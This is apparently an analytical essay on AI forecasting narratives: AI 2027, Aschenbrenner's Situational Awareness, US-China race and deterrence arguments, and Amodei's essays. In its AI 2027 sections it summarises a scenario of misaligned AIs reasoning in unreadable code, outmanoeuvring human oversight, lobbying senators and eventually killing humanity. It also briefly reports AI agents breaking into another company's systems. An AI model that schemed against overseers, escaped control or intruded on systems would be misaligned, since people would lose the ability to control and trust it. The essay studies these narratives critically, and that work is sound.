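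In the slowdown ending, the company spends a few months moving to a safer way of building AI. It works, though the people involved can't be certain of that because they had so little time to test it. The United States then makes a similar deal with China, whose AI is still misaligned.

Lifland said that the team tried for a while to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the problem within two or three months, but they could not make the international politics realistic. They considered this a useful finding, and it reflects their beliefs about Washington and Beijing. It may also reflect their earlier plot choices, since by October 2027 China already had a stolen model and the company had an AI that thinks in a code nobody can read. The authors acknowledge that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to spot,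 and their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

### Who acts, and who is missing

AI 2027 says that its goal is predictive accuracy and that it is not a recommendation. Yet much of what Freedman says about strategic narratives applies to it. It links events convincingly, and its two endings branch from one vote, which invites the reader to conclude that voting not to slow down was a mistake. A note on the website calls slowing down the better choice. Lifland also said that one reason to write a scenario is that it feels more pressing than an abstract argument.

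The protagonist is harder to identify than in most such stories. OpenBrain is at the centre, but its executives are nameless and mostly react to events. Agent-4 and Agent-5 behave far more like Freedman's strategists. Agent-5 builds coalitions, does favours for senators, waits for the right moment and makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. The humans' plan for staying in control depends on each AI model keeping the next one in line, and it fails at the first step.

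The decisive choice falls to a committee of ten people. If two of the six in the majority had voted the other way, the story would have taken the other branch. The vote makes a good climax and gives readers in government a clear moment to prepare for. But it also suggests that what matters most is having sensible people on one committee, although the plot contains plenty of other chances to change course. OpenBrain could have improved its security before the theft, American diplomats could have responded to China's approaches in August, and the company could have refused to let Agent-4 run its cybersecurity.

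Most other institutions matter little before the vote. Congress issues subpoenas but passes no law that changes anything, and courts play no part. OpenBrain's American competitors ask for regulation to slow it down, but they are too late. Britain, which had an agreement to see new models before deployment, learns nothing because OpenBrain has defined "deployment" to exclude use inside the company. The public appears mainly in opinion polls and at a protest of 10,000 people in Washington.

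The absence of legislatures and courts from AI 2027 may be a prediction rather than an oversight, since they would struggle to keep up with a takeoff lasting less than a year. That is reasonable if the takeoff is fast. But a reader who doesn't accept that speed may take the absence as evidence that these institutions are useless, when it follows from the assumption of a fast takeoff.

OpenBrain's lead is also an assumption, and it has held up poorly. In their review of the first year, the authors estimated that the top American companies were at most two months apart. If three companies are level, a committee that oversees only one can't slow the race by itself, and the American competitors would give it as strong a reason to continue as DeepCent does.

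### Being read and being acted on

The scenario attracted an unusual amount of attention. Lifland said the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and mostly positive. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, recommended the scenario as a way of noticing important questions, though he added that nobody has a crystal ball. Others turned its milestones into questions for forecasters.

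Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario, in an interview published as *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. In *AI #117*, the blogger thezvi called his remarks on AI "remarkably good thoughts". Others thought *AI 2027* had failed, since Vance had come away worrying about China.

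Both views have some merit. The idea of a pause had reached one of the most powerful people in the country, and he did not dismiss it. But he hesitated for the same reason the committee's majority gives in the story, and American officials had seen technology as a contest with China for years before *AI 2027* appeared. The scenario may have made him more open to a pause, given him a vivid example of the danger of one, or done neither. His answer in the interview doesn't show which, and nobody asked him the same question before he read it.

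Better evidence of influence would be a decision that officials explained by citing the scenario, or a memo showing that it changed their minds. Axios' *First look* (2026) said the Trump administration had only just come around to the idea of AI safety in July 2026, more than a year after Vance's interview. A lot had happened in AI by then, so the shift is weak evidence of the scenario's influence.

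There is stronger evidence that AI 2027 gave its authors access to policymakers. Kokotajlo reported on the AI Futures Project's blog that he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, though the senators may not act on his testimony.

Lifland thinks the scenario is also leading people into AI safety, and that many of them have a clearer idea of what could go wrong than if they had come some other way. That is plausible, but he is judging his own work, and some of them might have joined anyway.

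*AI 2027* didn't produce the debate it asked for. It invited readers to write alternative scenarios, with thousands of dollars in prizes planned. Some did, but Lifland was disappointed that few of the results were very good. Writing *AI 2027* had taken a team more than a year, and prizes of a few thousand dollars were never likely to persuade a sceptic to spend that long imagining a different future. As a result, *AI 2027* was the obvious choice for readers who wanted a complete, detailed story of the next few years.

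### Fiction and false precision

Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long criticised claims that AGI is near, called the scenario a work of fiction. Its authors would probably accept that much of it is invented. They compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027, and describe the scenario as one of many possible futures.

Calling AI 2027 fiction doesn't show that its forecast is wrong, however. It matters more whether readers can tell the inventions from the estimates, and AI 2027 deserves some credit for helping them do so. It says that the story mostly extends existing trends up to the end of 2026 and is much more uncertain after that. It also says that the climb from AI that can do most of a research engineer's job to AI that beats everyone at everything, which takes about a year in the story, could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower. That gives a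 range from under three months to about five years.

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, who examined the forecasting model behind the dates. The model relies on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI's "time horizon", the longest coding task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. AI 2027 noted that time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months since.

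In one version of AI 2027's model, each doubling of an AI's time horizon (the length of the tasks it can complete) takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6, the one after that 3.24, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 40 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite a little over three years after the start. If every doubling took 4 months instead, 40 months would bring ten doublings, and an AI that started with one-hour tasks would end up with tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a working year.

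An infinite horizon is less absurd than it sounds, because it only means that the length of a task no longer stops the AI. A competent engineer can likewise work on a project for as long as it takes. Two-month tasks may also require few skills that one-month tasks don't. But titotal pointed out that on a curve that reaches an infinite horizon, the forecast depends very little on how good AI is now. With steady doublings, an AI that starts with one-minute tasks would be able to do tasks that take a working year about two years later than one that starts with one-hour tasks. On the accelerating curve, it would be only about six months behind. The forecast depended mostly on the choice of curve, for which there was little evidence.

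Lifland accepted some of these points and changed the model. He also credited an earlier critic, Peter Johnson, with pointing out problems. In July 2025 the authors announced an updated forecast, with a median date for a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than before. Lifland did not accept titotal's broader view that this kind of exercise has little value, which he said was a separate argument from the criticisms of the model.

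The two are separate, but an embarrassing error on the website gives the second some support. The site had a graph of how the time horizon would grow, and the authors later found a mistake in how they had made its curve. They replaced it in December 2025, eight months after publication. Until then, readers had been looking at a curve that the model had not produced. Few would have noticed, since a graph on a handsome website looks carefully calculated. Other precise figures give the same impression, such as OpenBrain's net approval rating of −35%, which nobody could have calculated.

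AI 2027 argues that vague predictions are easier to get right but less useful, and that publishing numbers lets people see later who was right. The graph partly supports this, since the mistake could be found and corrected only because the published figures were exact. But only a few people will check a published number, and it also wins the trust of many who won't.

The best-known event in the scenario is its ending, in which a misaligned AI in control kills all humans. Lifland said that he gives this less than a 50% chance even if everything before it happens, and that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. He thinks that it would take such an AI very little to keep people alive. He also said that the team hadn't thought much about why the AI waits until 2030. Experiments on the conjunction fallacy suggest that a vivid, well-explained ending can easily seem more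 likely than the authors thought it was.

Some sceptics have replied with forecasts of their own. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a blog post written to put a prediction on record, forecasts that by Christmas 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. The post is far shorter than *AI 2027* and much less entertaining, but its forecast is the kind of disagreement that the *AI 2027* authors had asked for. By January 2028, readers should be able to compare both forecasts with what happened.

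### The moving dates

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when the project began, but by publication it had slipped to 2028, a year later than the title. In his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander acknowledged that it might be 2028 and that the matter was complicated. The authors chose 2027 because it was their mode, the single most likely year, which can come well before the median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029.

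The forecast dates moved later during 2025, and by the end of the year Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2030. Marcus and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, took this as a retreat from the scenario. On 22 November Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had only ever been the most likely year and that their medians had been somewhat later. They published a further clarification in January 2026. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, they complained that the media had misrepresented them and said they had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027.

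Then the dates moved earlier again. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had moved slightly earlier. They had also improved the model and relied less heavily on METR's time horizons.

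| When they gave it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029, AGI in 2030 | Automated coder in 2032, AGI in 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

The forecasts use different milestones, which makes the changes hard to follow. Lifland regards an automated coder as easier to achieve than the superhuman coder in the original forecast, so his move from 2030 to 2032 was bigger than it looks. Subtracting one median from another also doesn't give the length of the takeoff. Lifland's medians for an automated coder and for AGI are three years apart, but his median for the time between them is only about 15 months.

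This isn't a contradiction. A builder might think the foundations of a house have a 60% chance of taking one month, but will take eleven if the workers hit rock. He gives the same odds and durations for the roof, which depends on a separate supplier. The median for each job is one month, but there is only a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that both go smoothly, so the median for the whole house is twelve months, not two. AI forecasts also have a long tail of slow outcomes, which add up in the same way.

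### Grading the first year

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's 2025 predictions with what had happened. It concluded that, on quantitative measures, progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. AI agents appeared, struggled to find a mass market and changed the work of programmers, much as the scenario had predicted.

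The predictions varied a lot in accuracy. The scenario had models scoring 85% by mid-2025, up from 72%, on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted for the leading company. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The biggest disappointment was how much AI speeds up AI research, which the whole plot depends on. AI Futures Project now thinks it overestimated this speedup at the outset. In a reply to a reader, it explained that at that point METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools.

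The grade depends on how the results are averaged. The authors first averaged within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but 7 of the 15 concerned computing power, and the authors thought this gave that category too much weight. METR's time horizons were moving at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the authors' original model, but at only 66% of the pace of the faulty curve on the website. Someone could pick from these results to make the forecast look good or bad. The authors chose one of the less flattering figures, which counts in their favour, although they also designed the test and graded it themselves.

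At 65% of the scenario's pace, events set 21 months after publication would happen about 32 months after it, and events set at 32 months would happen at about 49. The 2027 takeoff would then run from about December 2027 to May 2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they adjusted their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

They later raised the grade to about 75%, in a note from July 2026, and then to between 70% and 90%. If one pace applied to everything, the same simple arithmetic would put the arrival of superintelligence between about March 2028 and January 2029. The authors say that extending trends is the easy part of the forecast. The story's acceleration begins in 2027, when AI starts to do most of the research, so a good grade for 2025 is weak evidence that the acceleration will happen.

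### A year in the title

Lifland said the name was part of why readers focused on dates more than he and his colleagues had expected. He thought this was partly good, because many people came to see that AGI could arrive soon. But some fixed on 2027 itself, and others were annoyed to learn that it was not the authors' median forecast.

Naming a year makes a story urgent and easy to check, but it also ties the story's other claims to that date. The central claim of AI 2027 is that once AI can do AI research, progress could outrun the people supposed to control it. If that happens in 2031, the claim will have been right despite the wrong year in the title. But a minister who had warned her colleagues about 2027 might struggle to get them to listen again in 2029, even though the reason for concern had not changed.

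Revising a date also looks different in a story than in a forecast. Forecasters are supposed to change their numbers as evidence comes in, and the authors did so in both directions within a year. To someone who remembers only the title, the same revisions look like excuses for a failed prophecy. The authors could have avoided some of this by putting a range of dates on the front page or leaving the year out of the title, but the scenario would have drawn less attention.

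In July 2026 the AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo, Larsen and four others. It calls for an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040, with companies in several countries developing AI slowly and openly. Larsen told Axios that the change should take perhaps a decade, "as opposed to just a single year". Kokotajlo thought it was worth recommending what would be good "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". The year in this title is a target, not a prediction, so if superintelligence arrives in 2032, the authors will have failed to persuade people.

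## Situational Awareness and the story of a race with China

In June 2024, ten months before AI 2027 described a Chinese rival, Leopold Aschenbrenner published Situational Awareness, a well-known 165-page series of essays about a contest between the United States and China to build superintelligence. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, until the company dismissed him that spring. He said one reason was a memo he had sent to the board about weak security.

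### From trend lines to a government project

Aschenbrenner (2024) begins *Situational Awareness* by extrapolating trends in AI progress. The computing power used to train leading models was growing roughly threefold a year. Better algorithms added about as much again, so effective computing power grew about tenfold a year. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and five more years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by about 100,000. He also expected large gains from turning chatbots into agents that can work on long tasks. He compared the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student, and he thought another step of that size made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

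Hundreds of millions of copies of this AI could then do AI research. People improving algorithms by half an order of magnitude a year would need ten years to make them 100,000 times more efficient. Aschenbrenner thought the copies could do it in a year or less. He may be right, but AI 2027 gave its AI researchers a much smaller speedup at first, because they had to wait for experiments.

The story has no opponent until the essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, where Aschenbrenner brings in China. He thought China was behind but could catch up by building faster and by stealing. In a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he considered American labs so insecure that Chinese spies could take the key algorithms. He expected even a short lead to be decisive in war. In 1991 a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground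 war in a hundred hours, and he argued that superintelligence could compress that much military progress into a year or two.

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will then take over. By 2027 or 2028, he expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. His precedents are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and March 2020, when American officials who had been dismissing Covid closed the country within weeks.

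In Aschenbrenner's story, only a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco, understand what is coming, and the governments in Washington and Beijing do not. He compares these insiders to Leo Szilard, the physicist who warned early that an atomic bomb was possible. A reader who finishes the essays can feel like one of the insiders.

Aschenbrenner wanted officials to treat AI as a matter of national security. He wanted companies to work with the military, build their data centres in the United States rather than in Gulf dictatorships, and secure their labs before key secrets leaked, which he expected to happen within 12 to 24 months. The essays contain no investment advice, but anybody who believed that trillions of dollars were about to go into chips and power stations had an obvious reason to invest in those industries.

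Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim about the government project was "not normative, but descriptive", but he also called the project "the only sane" option. Prediction and recommendation are hard to separate in practice, because an official who believes a government takeover is coming will start preparing for one, as the teller of a strategic narrative would hope.

The ending is the weakest part of the plot. Aschenbrenner thought an early safety treaty with China was fanciful. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, either side could win by cheating a little, just as ten hidden warheads would matter enormously in a world that was supposed to have none. He therefore thought the United States had to get well ahead first. A two-year lead would let it spend six months making its systems safe, which a two-month lead would not. Once it was clearly winning, it would offer China non-interference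 and a share of the benefits in return for accepting its safety rules.

That requires a nuclear-armed government to see that it is losing and then negotiate. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the incentives for a first strike would at least initially be "tremendous". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) objects that he seems to assume China would not start a preventive war, and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm it with acceptable losses. The paper adds that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner argues that the constitution, the courts and the habits of the armed forces have restrained American governments for two centuries. But those institutions have never had to restrain a government with a perfectly obedient robot army, which is the danger he describes in China.

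### What followed the essays

Much of what happened next looks like the story coming true, but the evidence that the essays caused any of it varies.

| What happened | When | Link to the essays |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner started an investment fund named after them | 2024 | Documented |
| Policymakers in Washington took them up | From 2024 | Claimed |
| A congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project-like programme | November 2024 | Later in time |
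| Companies announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan | January 2025 | Later in time |
| President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, using Manhattan Project language | November 2025 | Later in time |
| Washington loosened controls on chip exports | 2025 | Contrary to his advice |

Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund is the clearest case of someone acting on the story, though he also wrote the story. He launched the fund alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* reports that he had no professional investing experience, that he bought into companies that supply chips, cloud computing and power, and that the fund reportedly gained 270% after fees in the first five months of 2026.

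The fund had also borrowed heavily. When AI stocks fell in July, its lenders put pressure on it, and it sold its public holdings to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund (Semafor, *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses*). According to an investor letter reported in BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026), the fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. These figures imply that it had been up about 440% at the end of June (1.885 ÷ 0.35 = 5.39 times its starting value).

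The fund still managed more than $10 billion in November, mostly in private companies, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. It had an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, a leading AI company.

The collapse in July is little evidence about whether AGI will arrive in 2027. An investor can be right about the long-term outcome and still run out of money before it happens, since lenders can ask for their money back in any month. The profits are equally weak evidence for the political half of the essays, because shares in chip companies can rise without any government takeover. The profits do give Aschenbrenner a large interest in other people expecting an AI boom. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) mentioned his investment firm in its first sentence, but people who met the argument second-hand may not have known about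 it.

There is less evidence that the essay influenced officials. The Straits Times reports that it gained traction among policymakers in Washington but names none. Ivanka Trump recommended it publicly in September 2024, when her father was running for president, but she held no office.

The most striking resemblance to Situational Awareness is in the November 2024 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted Congress to fund leading AI and data-centre companies through long-term contracts, and the Pentagon to give their supplies top priority.

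The report appeared five months after the essays and had the same Manhattan Project analogy and the same rival, China. But Politico had already published Samuel Hammond's "We need a Manhattan Project for AI safety" in May 2023, and the rivalry with China was even older, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that the essays influenced the report.

The recommendation was also narrower than Aschenbrenner's project. He offered national-security hawks a reason to care about safety, and people worried about safety a reason to accept a race, because a long lead would serve both groups. The Commission called for a race but left out safety. Rendall and colleagues make a similar complaint about the Trump administration, which has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

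*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a detailed scorecard by a sympathetic but critical commentator, finds that most of the technical forecasts it examined had held up by May 2026. Aschenbrenner had predicted that models would use far more computing power to think before answering, and that data centres would face a shortage of electricity. He also expected models to master GPQA, a hard science test on which the best model had scored about 60%, within a generation or two. Models have since passed 90%.

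The political forecasts were much less accurate. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and no coalition of democracies had formed. The government scrapped a rule limiting chip exports in May 2025, and in December Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. American companies were building data centres in the Gulf with Washington's approval. The Genesis Mission assigned national laboratories to work on AI for science, but left the AI companies independent.

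This verdict is provisional, because the commentator chose which predictions to score and some of the deadlines run to 2028. Still, a plausible reason for the difference is that growth in computing power results from the decisions of many companies that want roughly the same thing, so one company changing its mind hardly affects the trend. But a government takeover depends on a few people, in this case including a president who preferred to sell the chips.

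The Manhattan Project may also be a poor guide to AI. Governments could keep the bomb to themselves partly because it needed enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make, but a thief can copy the weights of an AI model. *an ai manhattan project is not inevitable*, a blog post replying to Aschenbrenner, asks which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing. Its author doubts it would be the software that turns a model into a useful agent, because a few engineers at his company built some in a few months. Advanced chips are a better candidate, but the government has been selling those.

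### Whether a story can start a race

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, published an early warning about such stories, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks*. They distinguished the risks of describing AI development as a race from those of an actual race. Describing it as a race makes caution look weak and cooperation look naive, which can bring about a real race. An actual race would encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could end in armed conflict.

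A simple game shows when talk can have this effect. Suppose two governments each choose between developing AI carefully and rushing. Each gets 10 points if both are careful and 3 if both rush. A government that rushes alone gets 8, and one that is careful while its rival rushes gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival will rush, then on average:

Value of being careful = 10 × (1 − p)

Value of rushing = 8 × (1 − p) + 3 × p

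Being careful is better as long as p is below 40%. A government that puts p at 30% will take its time, but if a vivid account of its rival's ambitions raises that estimate to 50%, it will rush. The rival sees this and rushes too, and both get 3 points instead of 10. The account turns out to be true, though neither government wanted a race at the start.

If the reward for rushing alone rises from 8 to 12, rushing is better whatever the rival does, because 12 beats 10 and 3 beats 0, and neither side needs a story to start racing. Much of the disagreement is about which set of numbers is closer to the truth. Aschenbrenner thinks that whoever gets superintelligence first will have complete dominance, so the reward for rushing alone is enormous. Rendall and colleagues think the winner of a rushed race might lose control of what it had built, which would make winning worth far less than it appears.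 They also warn that a race could end in war, or with the other side ahead.

The Cold War had a race story of this kind. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union. The gap did not exist, as the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach America from its own territory. Kennedy's government still built a thousand Minuteman missiles, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union had built about as many of its own. The false story helped justify the American build-up, but Soviet leaders had other reasons for theirs, including their humiliation over Cuba.

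People who think competition exists whatever anyone calls it have plenty of evidence. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines that discusses Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern, concedes that in practice a race had "long since established itself". China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. American companies compete fiercely with each other, and would do so even if nobody in Washington mentioned China. Aschenbrenner himself expected the Chinese government to wake up to AI because it would see soaring AI revenues and AI systems doing the work of programmers.

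This reply shows that words alone probably don't start a race. They can still affect how companies and governments compete. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". If a safety rule delays a company by three months, a senator who sees only a market will weigh the delay against the harm the rule prevents, but one who sees a race has to count the delay as a gain for China.

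### What China is doing

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that calls the race for global dominance largely a fiction. According to the passage, the strong form of the story is promoted almost exclusively by people in the West, many of whom gain from it through investment or lighter regulation, and the real race to AGI is between companies based mainly in the United States. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh making much the same argument. Aschenbrenner's financial stake doesn't make his view of China wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people without one.

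Chinese policy fits the story only in part. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, but he also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". That August the government set targets for spreading AI through the economy, aiming for the use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027. By contrast, a state trying to reach superintelligence first might be expected to concentrate its computing power on a few giant training runs, as the Chinese leader does in AI 2027.

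Rendall and colleagues find that China's public statements and behaviour don't clearly suggest that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. Evidence on the other side includes the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of AI investment and a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Public documents can't settle the matter, because a secret programme would not appear in them.

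China's behaviour may not settle whether Aschenbrenner was right. He claimed that China would race once it woke up to AGI, not that it was already racing. If China starts a crash programme, that will support his story, and if it doesn't, he can say that it hasn't woken up yet. Britain's belief that Iraq had hidden weapons survived in a similar way when sites turned out to be empty. Aschenbrenner's dates make his story somewhat easier to test, because he expected a formidable Chinese effort by about the time of the American project. If there is no such effort by the end of 2028, his story will have failed on this point.

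*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) offers another kind of evidence, drawn from several years of running a wargame called Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments and AI companies. Those playing China tended to give priority to safe AI, and took safety at least as seriously as those playing the United States. Players usually played the companies as the most reckless actors. The game's organisers live in Britain and the United States and are committed to Western values, but they came to fear a war over AI more and a Chinese victory less. The games show how the players imagine China, but not how its government would behave.

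### The same rivalry as deterrence

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which keeps the two rivals and the powerful technology of *Situational Awareness* but changes the plot. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplied data for training AI models. They also thought that superintelligence could give one country a decisive advantage, and inferred that its rivals would never allow it.

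*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country that saw a rival getting close to AI dominance could spy on the project, sabotage it quietly, attack its power supply with malware and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Since each side could do this to the other, neither could expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In this story, an American Manhattan Project for AI would be a bad idea, because a huge data centre in the desert is visible from space and would invite an attack.

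| | Aschenbrenner | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Rendall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps the world safe | A long American lead | Each side's ability to stop the other | Neither side racing |
| What to do first | Lock down the labs and bring in the government | Make clear which projects would provoke sabotage | Work on safety, alone and with China |
| When to deal with China | Once America is clearly winning | Before anyone gets close | Now |

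Aschenbrenner and the three advocates of deterrence all want to keep model weights away from terrorists and to make more chips in the United States, but they disagree about what a rival should be able to see. If the United States is trying to win, it should hide as much as it can, whereas if it is relying on deterrence, it needs China to know that it is not rushing to build superintelligence, because a frightened rival might attack on suspicion alone.

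The main difficulty with the deterrence plot is that states would have to guess when to act. Nuclear retaliation responds to an event that nobody could miss, whereas sabotage would have to come before the dangerous event. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. An ordinary training run and a bid for dominance could look alike from outside. Destroying a data centre would also leave copies of the model intact elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

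Acting on the deterrence story could also cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. If both countries prepare malware for each other's power stations, each may mistake the other's preparations for the start of an attack. The political scientist James Fearon doubts a premise that both plots share, arguing that countermeasures could protect submarines and missiles even from a superintelligent opponent. Being first would then matter less, and countries would have less reason to race or to sabotage each other.

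### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese leaders talked about AI while officials in Washington were describing a race. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Commission called for its Manhattan Project three days later.

In September 2026, Trump was still proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Less than two weeks after the New York Times quoted him, and after a summit with Xi, his government announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). According to the American account, both sides had agreed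 to the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term.

The talks mean something different in each plot. In Aschenbrenner's, serious limits have to wait until the United States is clearly winning. An early agreement to restrict superintelligence that both countries kept would therefore be evidence against him, but a channel for reporting accidents would not. For supporters of deterrence, the channel resembles the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, because it lets each side explain an alarming event before the other reacts. Rendall and colleagues would want the talks to lead to joint safety research, which they think might succeed even if attempts to limit AI's capabilities fail.

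## Company leaders' essays and the campaign to slow AI development

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote about the race to superintelligence after OpenAI had dismissed him, whereas Dario Amodei writes about it while running Anthropic, one of the companies in the race. Amodei can therefore act on his own story, but he also has a commercial interest in it. He began his career as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 and later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the essays he has published since October 2024, his description of the technology stays much the same, but his recommendations have changed a great deal.

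### Amodei's changing story

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the benefits of AI. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, and thought it could arrive as early as 2026. It might then fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He reasoned that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of that progress, that the same few people often make these discoveries, and that many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a general tool for editing genes. If a shortage of talent holds such discoveries back, far more talent should speed them up, perhaps tenfold. He thought the gain might be larger, but he was very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress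 into one, because experiments would still take time.

Amodei saw no reason to think AI would favour democracy in the same way, so he proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, keep them from its rivals and build quickly. It would then use military superiority as a stick and a share of AI's benefits as a carrot until the rivals gave up competing. The result might be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei wrote that he was telling this story because fear was not enough to motivate people and they also needed hope.

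Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, replied that the entente was "fundamentally flawed" and against America's security interests. The entente has the same weakness as Aschenbrenner's ending, since both depend on a losing rival accepting terms.

By January 2026 Amodei was writing about the dangers of AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asked readers to suppose that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. A national security adviser would ask what these people wanted, whether terrorists could hire them, and whether a dictator controlled them. She would also worry about mass unemployment and the side effects of so much change at once.

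Amodei ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors who might use AI to seize power, followed by democracies with strong AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, which he admitted was "somewhat awkward" to say. He wanted people close to the technology to begin by telling the truth about it. He also wanted laws requiring companies to disclose what they found in their models, and a ban on selling chips to China, which would give democracies a few years' lead that they could use to build more carefully.

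In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown in AI development because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

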